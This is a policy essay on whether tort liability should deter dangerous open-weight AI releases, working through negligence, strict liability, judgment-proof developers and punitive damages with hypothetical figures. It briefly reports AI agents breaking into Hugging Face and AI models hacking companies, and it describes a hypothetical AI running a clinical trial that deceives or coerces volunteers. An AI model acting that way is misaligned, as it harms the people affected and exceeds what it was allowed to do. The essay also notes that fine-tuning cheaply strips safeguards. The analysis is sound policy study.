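# Deterring dangerous open-weight AI releases as the purpose of liability

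## Open-weight release, liability and the dispute over chilling

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the company keeps the model on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, so the company can monitor their use and withdraw access. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models. The term covers less than "open source", since many of these companies do not disclose their training data.

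People can do harm with either kind of model, and legislators, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about when the developer should pay for it. Opponents of liability raise the chilling-effect objection, which is that liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly and that the public would lose out. Some supporters give the deterrence reply, which is that liability is meant to discourage dangerous releases, and that discouraging harmless ones is a calibration problem to be solved by adjusting the rule.

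### What the developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights is irrevocable. Copies spread quickly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter campaigning for open weights that Microsoft and Nvidia backed, says that the weights are then "beyond the original developer's control". A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, and the operator of a hosted model can patch it or switch it off. A developer that has published weights can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it. Liability therefore has to work mainly before the release if it is to change what such a developer does.

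Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can cheaply undo this. Transformer counts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In a joint paper on open-weight risks, Microsoft and Nvidia warned business users that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A court would then have to decide how much credit a developer deserves for a precaution that the developer knew others could remove.

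The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it on their own hardware. When Anthropic found that people had used its hosted model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such warning, and after an attack it may have no records showing how the attacker used the model.

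However, hosting a model does not guarantee control over it. Drawing on press reports, Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later.

### Three rules of liability

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and lets an injured person sue for damages. More than one company may be liable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil considers a model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third sells. The victim could sue all three. In some US states the victim may collect full damages from any one of the liable companies, which then seeks the others' shares from them. Elsewhere, each company pays only in proportion to its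 fault. With an open model, the person who did the harm may be anonymous or unable to pay, which leaves the original developer as the obvious defendant.

Negligence makes people liable only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts usually ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to treat AI developers the same way, examining their tests and safety training but not the decision to train and deploy the model. It is unclear how courts would treat publishing a model's weights. A judge could see it as part of the decision to deploy, or as a careless way to deploy a model when hosting it would have been safer.

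Strict liability makes people pay for harm whether or not they took reasonable care. Courts impose it on activities they consider abnormally dangerous. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, pays for a neighbour's injury from flying rubble even if the crew took every sensible precaution. Since care is no defence, a firm that wants to be sure of avoiding liability has to do less of the activity or give it up, which is why strict liability is so prominent in arguments about open release. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, Kahn (2026) lists a possible loss of open-source development among its drawbacks.

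Products liability covers defects in goods, so a shopper who falls ill from a contaminated tin of soup can sue the manufacturer without finding out which worker made the mistake. Design-defect cases often depend on whether the maker had a feasible safer alternative. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that lay juries may misjudge this and leave AI companies unable to buy insurance. Plaintiffs would presumably argue that hosting the model was a safer alternative to publishing its weights. Giving the weights away may not protect developers. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, observes that the common law makes no exception for charity when donated food makes someone ill, although legislatures have added some safe harbours that shield donors who meet stated conditions. Choi adds that, in practice, open-source software has long escaped tort liability. McCabe, in *Who should be held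 responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that courts have yet to test fully how any of these rules apply to AI.

### The chilling-effect objection

The objection came to prominence in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill (later vetoed) on the liability of developers of very expensive models for catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, predicted in a passage that Reason quotes that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains how this could happen without any lawsuit. Meta could not prevent strangers from fine-tuning its models to remove the safeguards. If a law could be read in a way that would cost the company millions of dollars, its lawyers will advise it to withhold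 the weights, so even a developer that would have won in court does not release them.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, contains the most developed version of the case against liability. The essay concedes that people can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes trivially, and that its developer has limited ability to see misuse and may be unable to withdraw the model. It argues that these same facts make liability harder on open developers. When a court or statute demands reasonable care, a closed developer can point to filters, monitoring and suspended accounts because it has custody of its model, while an open developer has no such measures to show. Closed companies have also largely set the customs that determine what counts as reasonable, so even a rule that does not mention openness weighs more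 heavily on open developers. Exempting cheap models only delays the problem, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold then faces "uncertain and indeterminate liability".

The essayist expects the best open models to stay permanently behind the best closed ones, with businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a few firms they cannot inspect. The losses would be wide because many people build on each release. By the essayist's count, developers had shared over 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. Others can also reduce risk after a release, including companies that filter prompts and suppliers that control weapon ingredients.

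Part of the essay is out of date. It said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the lack of expert agreement about several risks. Since then, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have hacked companies, as McCabe reports, and Anthropic has found the misuse of Claude described above. These were hosted models, so the incidents do not show that open release has caused serious harm, but they make it harder to treat the capabilities as speculative. The point about custody is unaffected because it does not depend on how dangerous the models are.

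The largest show of support for open weights came in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American ones, had alarmed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group of companies responded with the open letter on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 initial signatories. OpenAI and Google joined within days, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). By September, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations had signed, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026).

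The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve security, because defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers will use, and because many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. That same month, for example, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports.

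The letter does not mention liability. Its signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but a company could sign it and still accept that it should pay for a catastrophe. The letter is relevant to liability because a large enough expected payment can keep a model off the internet as surely as a ban. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that open models make more valuable, just as Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells access to closed models.

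Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on open-weight models on 27 July. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning them, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones, but he too does not discuss liability.

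### The deterrence reply

During the debate over SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that he supported open source, and told Lawfare that people could already sue AI developers under existing law. His point about existing law counts against the prediction that the bill would chill open-weight releases. He did not reply that liability is meant to deter dangerous releases. If the bill added little to the existing risk of lawsuits, it would have deterred few releases, whether harmless or dangerous.

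Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted that SB 1047 might stop some releases and welcomed that prospect. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI in July 2024. A month later, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, he wrote that this would happen only if the model enabled a catastrophe that its user could not have caused by other means, and the developer could not take reasonable care against this and still release as planned. He saw no reason to want such a release. He argued that any special burden on open models would arise "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

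Scott Alexander made the same reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He conceded that once models could help to build nuclear weapons or engineer viruses, companies would be unable to publish them, because users could train the safeguards away. He commented, "Sounds . . . good?", though he said he did not know whether this would end cutting-edge open models. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* described the chilling of open frontier models as a serious concern but noted that some people regarded it as a good thing.

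On this view, liability is meant to discourage releases whose expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) exceeds their whole benefit to society. This is intended deterrence. Discouraging a release whose whole benefit exceeds its expected harm is collateral deterrence, which the reply accepts as a real problem. The remedy is to keep liability but change the threshold, the standard of care or the damages. Alexander's post contains a small example of such a change. He expected the bill's computing threshold to cover some models that would later prove safe, and thought that lawmakers should then raise it. He called that outcome very optimistic.

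Mowshowitz was defending a version of the bill under which a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable. His argument does not fully apply to strict liability, under which a careful developer also pays for harm and may hold back a model that is worth its risks. Even under negligence, the phrase "to the extent that" assumes that courts can measure danger fairly well. Understanding AI gives the example of trucks, which a bomber can fill with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would ever do so, they might have to stop making trucks, and the public would be worse off. This is an argument against a rule that counts only harms, but a much weaker one against a rule that also weighs benefits. It was uncertain whether SB 1047 let a developer cite its model's benefits in its defence.

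Many other writers defend AI liability without making this reply. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that generosity does not excuse a developer from taking due care. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, and he starts by asking who should pay when models go wrong. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the objection that state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. Someone could accept all these arguments and still regret every open release that liability prevented. Weil comes closest to the reply in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He says there that liability would slow developers only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. But he is discussing AI deployment in general, and his remarks there on open weights mostly concern harms too indirect for a lawsuit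 to address.

The deterrence reply depends on three assumptions that its defenders mostly took for granted. The first is that damages are set at the right level. A developer compares the damages it expects to pay with its own gain, whereas the intended deterrence is defined by the harm and benefit to everyone. The second is that deterring a release reduces harm. Keeping one set of weights private protects nobody if an equally dangerous model is already available, perhaps from a company in a country where the victims cannot enforce a judgment. The third is that legislators and courts can distinguish dangerous releases from harmless ones clearly enough for a developer's lawyers to know, before publication, which kind a release would be.

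## How liability puts a price on the decision to release

Publishing a model's weights can bring a developer publicity, help from outside programmers and demand for other things it sells. If a criminal then uses the weights to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Economists call such a loss a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negative externalities are the core problem with advanced AI and that liability addresses them directly.

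### The developer's calculation

Suppose that a developer has trained a model and is choosing between hosting it and publishing the weights. Let *g* be the extra money the developer would make by publishing, *p* the extra chance of harm to outsiders, and *H* the size of that harm. Without liability, the developer publishes whenever *g* is above zero, however large *p* and *H* may be. If the developer expects to pay a fraction *s* of the harm in damages, it publishes only if

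*g* > *s* × *p* × *H*

If liability is strict, victims can prove their cases, and the developer can pay in full, then *s* equals 1 and the developer bears the whole expected cost of the harm. It can then expect to pay almost nothing for a safe release and a great deal for a dangerous one, even though no official has judged in advance which releases are safe.

A tax on risky releases could do the same in principle, but Weil thinks liability suits AI better. He contrasts AI with climate change, where economists can estimate the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. He expects that the danger added by an AI company's decision will be hard to estimate beforehand, but that people will often be able to trace harm to a particular system once it has happened. He admits that this will not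 always be possible, and published weights make it harder.

Courts award damages years after a release, so liability influences the decision to release through what the developer expects to pay, which depends heavily on its own estimate of the risk. Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability can function while experts disagree about AI's dangers, since courts assign responsibility after an injury and lawmakers do not have to settle the argument first. Lawmakers can indeed leave the question open, but a developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless will put *p* close to zero and publish. To address reckless developers, Weil's 2024 article proposes requiring them to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The developer would then have to convince a more cautious insurer that the model was safe, and pay the premium before the release.

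The idea that people should pay for the damage their activities cause is much older than AI. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine had set fire to a haystack. The English court said, in a judgment quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. In its view, the owner of a profitable machine can compensate the victims and carry on, but if the owner's reward will not cover the damage, the machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

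This is close to the deterrence reply, but the court compared the damage with the owner's reward and left out the benefit to everyone else. A release could therefore fail the court's test even if it did more good than harm.

### Three invented releases

The table describes three hypothetical releases by a developer with $5 billion in assets. It counts only the additional gains, benefits and harms from publishing the weights instead of hosting the model, and the harm falls entirely on outsiders. The last column assumes strict liability and damages paid in full.

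| Release | Cost of training | Developer's gain | Benefit to others | Possible harm | Expected harm | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $200 million | 2% chance of $100 million | $2 million | Publish |
| B | $150 million | $20 million | $400 million | 2% chance of $3 billion | $60 million | Host |
| C (a year later) | $80 million | $50 million | $500 million | 0.5% chance of $400 billion | $2 billion | Host |

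The developer has already spent the training money, so that cost does not affect its choice. If it publishes A, it expects to pay $2 million in liability and still comes out $3 million ahead. If it publishes C, it expects to pay $2 billion and gain only $50 million. Publishing C would also be a net loss for society, because the total gains, including the benefit to others, are only $550 million. If the developer hosts C instead, liability has deterred the release as intended.

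B is the disputed case. The developer would gain $20 million and expects to pay $60 million, so it keeps the weights private. Someone who agreed with the court in *Powell v Fall* would approve, because the developer's reward does not cover the damage. A critic of liability would say that publishing B creates $420 million of benefits for $60 million of expected harm, so the public loses $360 million on balance when the weights stay private. Under this report's definitions, the critic is right that the deterrence is collateral, because strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm when it receives less than 5% of the benefit. Weil writes that strict liability, "properly applied", would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. For B, that is true only if one counts just the developer's benefits.

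The developer's gain from B is a third of the expected harm, and its gain from C is a fortieth. It will publish B if it expects to pay less than a third of the harm, but will publish C only if it expects to pay less than a fortieth. If it expected to pay a tenth, it would publish B and host C, which is the result that supporters of the deterrence reply say they want. It would publish A even if damages and legal fees came to twice the harm. The fraction it expects to pay depends on whether judges require proof of fault, how they divide responsibility, and how much of the harm the victims can trace to the model.

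### Care and activity

Negligence and strict liability affect different decisions. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan, citing Shavell's 2018 article, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for taking that route. If he had to pay for every injury he caused, regardless of fault, he would take the long route only when the view was worth more to him than the added risk to others. Economists conclude that negligence can produce the right amount of care, but only strict liability also produces the right amount of driving.

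For open weights, the amount of activity matters more than usual because care can achieve less. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Ramakrishnan writes that they have not yet succeeded and may never do so. Porcaro gives nuclear waste as an example of something that stays hazardous despite every precaution. A model may likewise stay hazardous after its developer has tested it thoroughly, and the main way left to reduce the risk is to keep the weights private.

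With frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, Weil expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established safety techniques. He does not expect them to examine the decision to deploy a model, which is a choice about whether to engage in the activity at all.

Suppose that the 2% risk from B remains after the developer has done everything a court would expect. If Weil is right, the developer would owe nothing in negligence, so it would publish B, and C for the same reason. Under strict liability it would host both instead. Strict liability would also encourage the developer to invent new safety measures, since it would benefit from any reduction in the expected harm. A company that fears only negligence claims can stop once it has adopted the established measures.

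In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer law review article, Weil names the need to prove negligence as one of two key failings of current law. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, would remove that need by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

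### Why the price falls on the release

A company that hosts its model can keep reducing its expected damages after launch. It can monitor use, suspend accounts and, as Ramakrishnan notes, check customers' identities or professions before giving them access to sensitive capabilities. It could also charge risky customers more or require them to carry insurance.

A carmaker can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of each car, so buyers pay for the danger and some decide not to buy. A developer that publishes its weights for free can't do this, and it has no contract through which to charge users for the risk they create. One upload can supply every user in the world, so the developer can respond to the expected cost of liability only when it decides whether to publish.

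The developer of B also has to decide whether to release the model before it knows exactly what the model can do. A little fine-tuning or additional software can make a model much better at a task, and Ramakrishnan notes that people may discover the most effective methods only after the release. The developer would therefore have to estimate what strangers might later get the model to do.

The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the release. He argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controls. For example, a model may write a command that deletes a company's database, but the people who built the product around the model decide whether the command can run and whether a human must approve it first. Similarly, someone who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible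 for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, goes further. According to Ramakrishnan, Ng thinks that only particular applications should create liability, never the underlying model.

Ramakrishnan rejects Ng's position, but two of his own examples show why control matters. In the first, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would, or should, make the original developer pay in either case merely because it supplied the model. Judges have likewise generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings, on the ground that the danger lies in how people use guns and not in the sale. *Powell v Fall*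 concerned the person who used the machine, whereas an open-weight developer supplies a model for others to use.

The control argument is most convincing when a business stands between the model and the victim. A hospital or software company can add approval steps, buy insurance and pay damages. When a terrorist downloads the weights and runs them at home, no such business is involved, and a lawsuit is unlikely to worry the terrorist. Drupal's founder accepts much of this. He holds model developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and agrees that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, publishing it could be anyone's last chance at meaningful control. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one eventually would.

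His principle therefore leaves the developer partly responsible, and its share of the blame could determine whether it publishes B. If courts assigned it a quarter, it would expect to pay $15 million for B and would publish it. It would expect to pay $500 million for C, so it would still host C. But where victims can collect full damages from any one liable party, the developer may have to pay the whole amount, and would then keep B private.

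Liability would not cover some other harms, however courts divided the blame. In Weil's example, Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its Llama 4 model. But if Chinese companies began to catch up by learning from Llama 4, and OpenAI hurried in response and released something harmful, Weil thinks nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable. A developer that counted only the harms it could be sued for would underestimate the harm from publishing a model. Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

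### Open, staged and hosted release

A developer that decides against publishing its weights can still host the model, as in the examples, or choose an option between hosting and publishing. Under what Ramakrishnan calls structured release, vetted researchers and companies might receive the weights while the public uses a hosted version. In a staged release, access widens over time. Organisations that run critical infrastructure might get a model first, so that they can fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the model. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted early access to powerful recent models.

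Suppose that giving B's weights to vetted researchers would earn the developer $4 million more than hosting alone and would cause $1 million of expected harm. Without liability, the developer would still publish to everyone for $20 million. Under strict liability, it would give the weights only to the researchers. The public would lose less than the $400 million in the table, because some of that benefit comes from research that vetted researchers could still do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of studying how a model works internally, which generally requires access to the weights. Start-ups that wanted to run B on their own computers would still be unable to do so.

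Weil expects liability to work mostly this way wherever companies can reduce risks substantially without giving up much of the benefit. But liability can also push developers towards open release, because published weights leave no company logs to show which model an attacker used. If B's victims could prove the connection in only a quarter of cases, the developer would expect to pay $15 million and would publish, even though the release would be just as dangerous.

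Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability makes this problem worse. Under negligence, a developer that chooses the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court, which partly offsets the advantage of being hard to trace. He sees no similar offset under strict liability. But he overlooks that a strictly liable developer must also pay for any additional harm that victims trace to it. It would gain from publishing only if the missing evidence reduced its expected liability by more than the added danger increased it. That might well be true for a cyberattack by an anonymous group, but investigators of a catastrophe would search much harder for the source.

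A developer might also avoid products liability by giving away a model that it might otherwise have sold. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil says that products liability does not cover free models. Ramakrishnan is less certain. He writes that a company that publishes weights to increase demand for something else it sells might count as a commercial distributor, while one with no commercial motive almost certainly would not. Even if Weil is right, the developer would still face negligence claims.

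### Whether negligence reaches the release

The difference between the two main rules depends heavily on whether a court can find the decision to release negligent in itself. Weil makes his strongest claim that it cannot in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil argues that some AI failures arise from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Since there is no reasonable precaution the developer should have taken, he writes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

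Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have taken the precaution of not releasing the model. Releasing a dangerous model can be described as doing too much of an activity or as releasing models carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. Even if a court preferred the first, it could still hold that the developer should not have released the model, and he cites two cases in which judges reasoned this way. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that a drug company's duty of care can go beyond warning patients and require it to keep a drug off the market. The company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground injured a woman on the road. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without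 creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

Ramakrishnan also notes that, under California's standard jury instructions, jurors must ask whether a reasonably careful person would have done what the defendant did. The instructions do not include the economists' distinction between care and activity. He looked for AI developers that had defended themselves by saying their model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not reduce a serious danger and had released the model anyway would risk punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

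The two cases show that negligence can apply to a decision to go ahead. Weil had already conceded something similar to Cognitive Revolution, saying that the narrow inquiry is how courts behave in practice and is "not part of the black letter doctrine", meaning the settled rules. That leaves his claim as a prediction about how judges will treat AI developers.

For open weights, that prediction is more plausible than Ramakrishnan's cases make it seem. The test in *Lance* concerns a drug that nobody should take, whereas nearly everyone who downloaded C might use it harmlessly. In *Bolton*, the injured woman lost because the House of Lords thought the chance of a ball hitting someone on the road was very small. C also has a small chance of doing harm, but the harm would be vastly greater, and a court would have to consider both likelihood and severity. Ramakrishnan's examples of developers who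 could expect to face a jury involve models that malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. A case would be harder to win if a published model worked as intended and a stranger misused it. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may have to limit the duty of care for some misuse of AI too.

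If judges did examine the release itself, negligence could produce better results than strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites a legal test under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the social utility of the defendant's conduct. A court that knew the figures in the table would find the developer negligent for publishing C, where $2 billion of expected harm outweighs $550 million of benefits, but not for publishing B. Liability would then deter C, as intended, without collateral deterrence of B. A real court would have to estimate those figures after a disaster, while experts for each side disputed them. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply because judges do not have to define reasonable care in a highly technical field.

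Until a court rules on an open-weight release, a developer's lawyers can only estimate the chance that it would find the release negligent. Given the figures in the table, the developer would host B rather than release its weights only if it put that chance above one in three, but it would host C if the chance were above one in 40. Even if Weil's prediction had a 95% chance of being right, the threat of a negligence claim would therefore keep C's weights private, provided that the developer expected to pay the damages in full. With assets of $5 billion, it could pay about an eightieth of the $400 billion in damages.

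## Catastrophic harms that a developer could never pay for

The developer's $5 billion in assets would cover any harm from A or B, but not from C. A court could award C's victims $400 billion, but the developer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. Under strict liability, it therefore expects to pay 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million. It publishes C because doing so earns it $50 million.

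The developer still keeps B private, because it could pay for all the harm B might do. Strict liability would thus stop B, which benefits the public on balance, and allow C, which leaves the public $1.45 billion worse off. This is a serious problem for the deterrence reply, because its supporters care most about deterring releases like C.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

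If the developer's assets are *A*, and victims can prove their cases, a strictly liable developer publishes when

*g* > *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, its size makes no difference. The developer would publish C just as readily if the catastrophe did $4 trillion of harm.

A company with more than $10 billion would expect to pay more than $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), which is the gain from publishing, so it would host C instead. A start-up with $500 million would expect to pay only $2.5 million, so it would publish. Liability therefore does least to discourage the developers that could compensate the fewest victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) mentions that owners can shield assets from liability, so large companies may behave like small ones too.

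The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make it harder for developers to avoid paying. It allows class actions, bars forced arbitration and liability waivers, and voids contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. These provisions would help victims reach the developer's assets but would not increase those assets.

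### Care near insolvency

Shavell found that judgment-proof parties, who can't pay in full for the harm they cause, also take too little care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which reduce the chance of catastrophe by different amounts. The table shows what each would cost under strict liability.

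| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected payment | Total cost to developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

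The developer chooses the basic regime, which costs $10 million and saves it $50 million. Upgrading to the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save it only $25 million. The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that causes a catastrophe goes bankrupt however careful it was, so care only makes bankruptcy less likely. Under negligence, a careful developer may owe nothing even if the catastrophe happens. He adds that negligence would let a company's chief lawyer tell its executives that better testing offers some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer would lack this argument, and businesspeople and programmers, who may worry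 less about the risks, would make more of the decisions.

Suppose courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer would spend $50 million on it and owe no damages, whereas the basic regime would cost $60 million including expected damages. It would choose the advanced regime, even if it thought there was up to a 40% chance that a court would still find it negligent.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak. The regime costs $200 million, while a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million. If courts insisted on the comprehensive regime, as the last column suggests they should, neither of the cheaper regimes would protect the developer from liability, and it would go back to the basic one. Courts could get the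 developer to adopt the advanced regime only by requiring less care than the danger warrants. In Shavell's 1986 model, too, a party with few enough assets ignores the legal standard and takes as little care as it would under strict liability.

That model also treats care as effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Shavell's 2005 article gives one reason that monetary costs matter. If a party goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the precautions effectively cost it less. He adds that this matters less when an accident is unlikely. In Ramakrishnan's example, it lowers the cost of the $50 million regime by only $250,000, far too little to change the developer's choice.

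Neither rule would keep C's weights private. Suppose the developer has already taken every precaution it can and the 0.5% risk remains, so it can escape liability only by hosting the model. Even if a court were certain to find the release negligent, the developer would have to give up $50 million by hosting to avoid an expected payment of $25 million.

### Punitive damages for smaller incidents

Weil has proposed making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. A dangerous model may first cause a smaller harm that its developer can afford to pay for. In that case, Weil would have the court award punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect how much worse things could have gone. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become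 ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system's faults came to light through limited harm. If releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would pay a millionth of the estimated cost of human extinction, divided among the successful cases.

Suppose C also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million incident. Compensation for it raises the developer's expected payments by $10 million, to $35 million, and the developer still publishes. If punitive damages could take everything the developer owned after such an incident, its expected payments would be about $525 million (10% of $5 billion for the incident plus 0.5% of $5 billion for the catastrophe), so it would host C instead. Punitive damages make the developer much more likely to lose everything it owns, though they don't increase the most it can lose.

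Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages due to each plaintiff in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm for which victims could never collect damages, either because it exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay or because no working court would be left. For C, *N* is 0.5% of $395 billion, or about $2 billion. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. The plaintiff's share is *CP* divided by *CT*.

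The last fraction depends on how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which Weil measures with an elasticity. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EP* is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average for all the injuries.

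Suppose that the catastrophe C could cause is an attack on a national power grid, and that criminals have already used C to shut down a hospital's computers and to send fraudulent invoices, doing $50 million of harm each time. Safeguards that halved the risk to hospitals would also halve the risk to the grid, while safeguards that halved the risk of fraud would reduce the risk to the grid by only 10%. The average elasticity is 0.6. Of the $2 billion in punitive damages, the hospital would receive about $1.67 billion and the victims of fraud about $330 million. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to prevent attacks on hospitals, and the same measures would help protect the grid.

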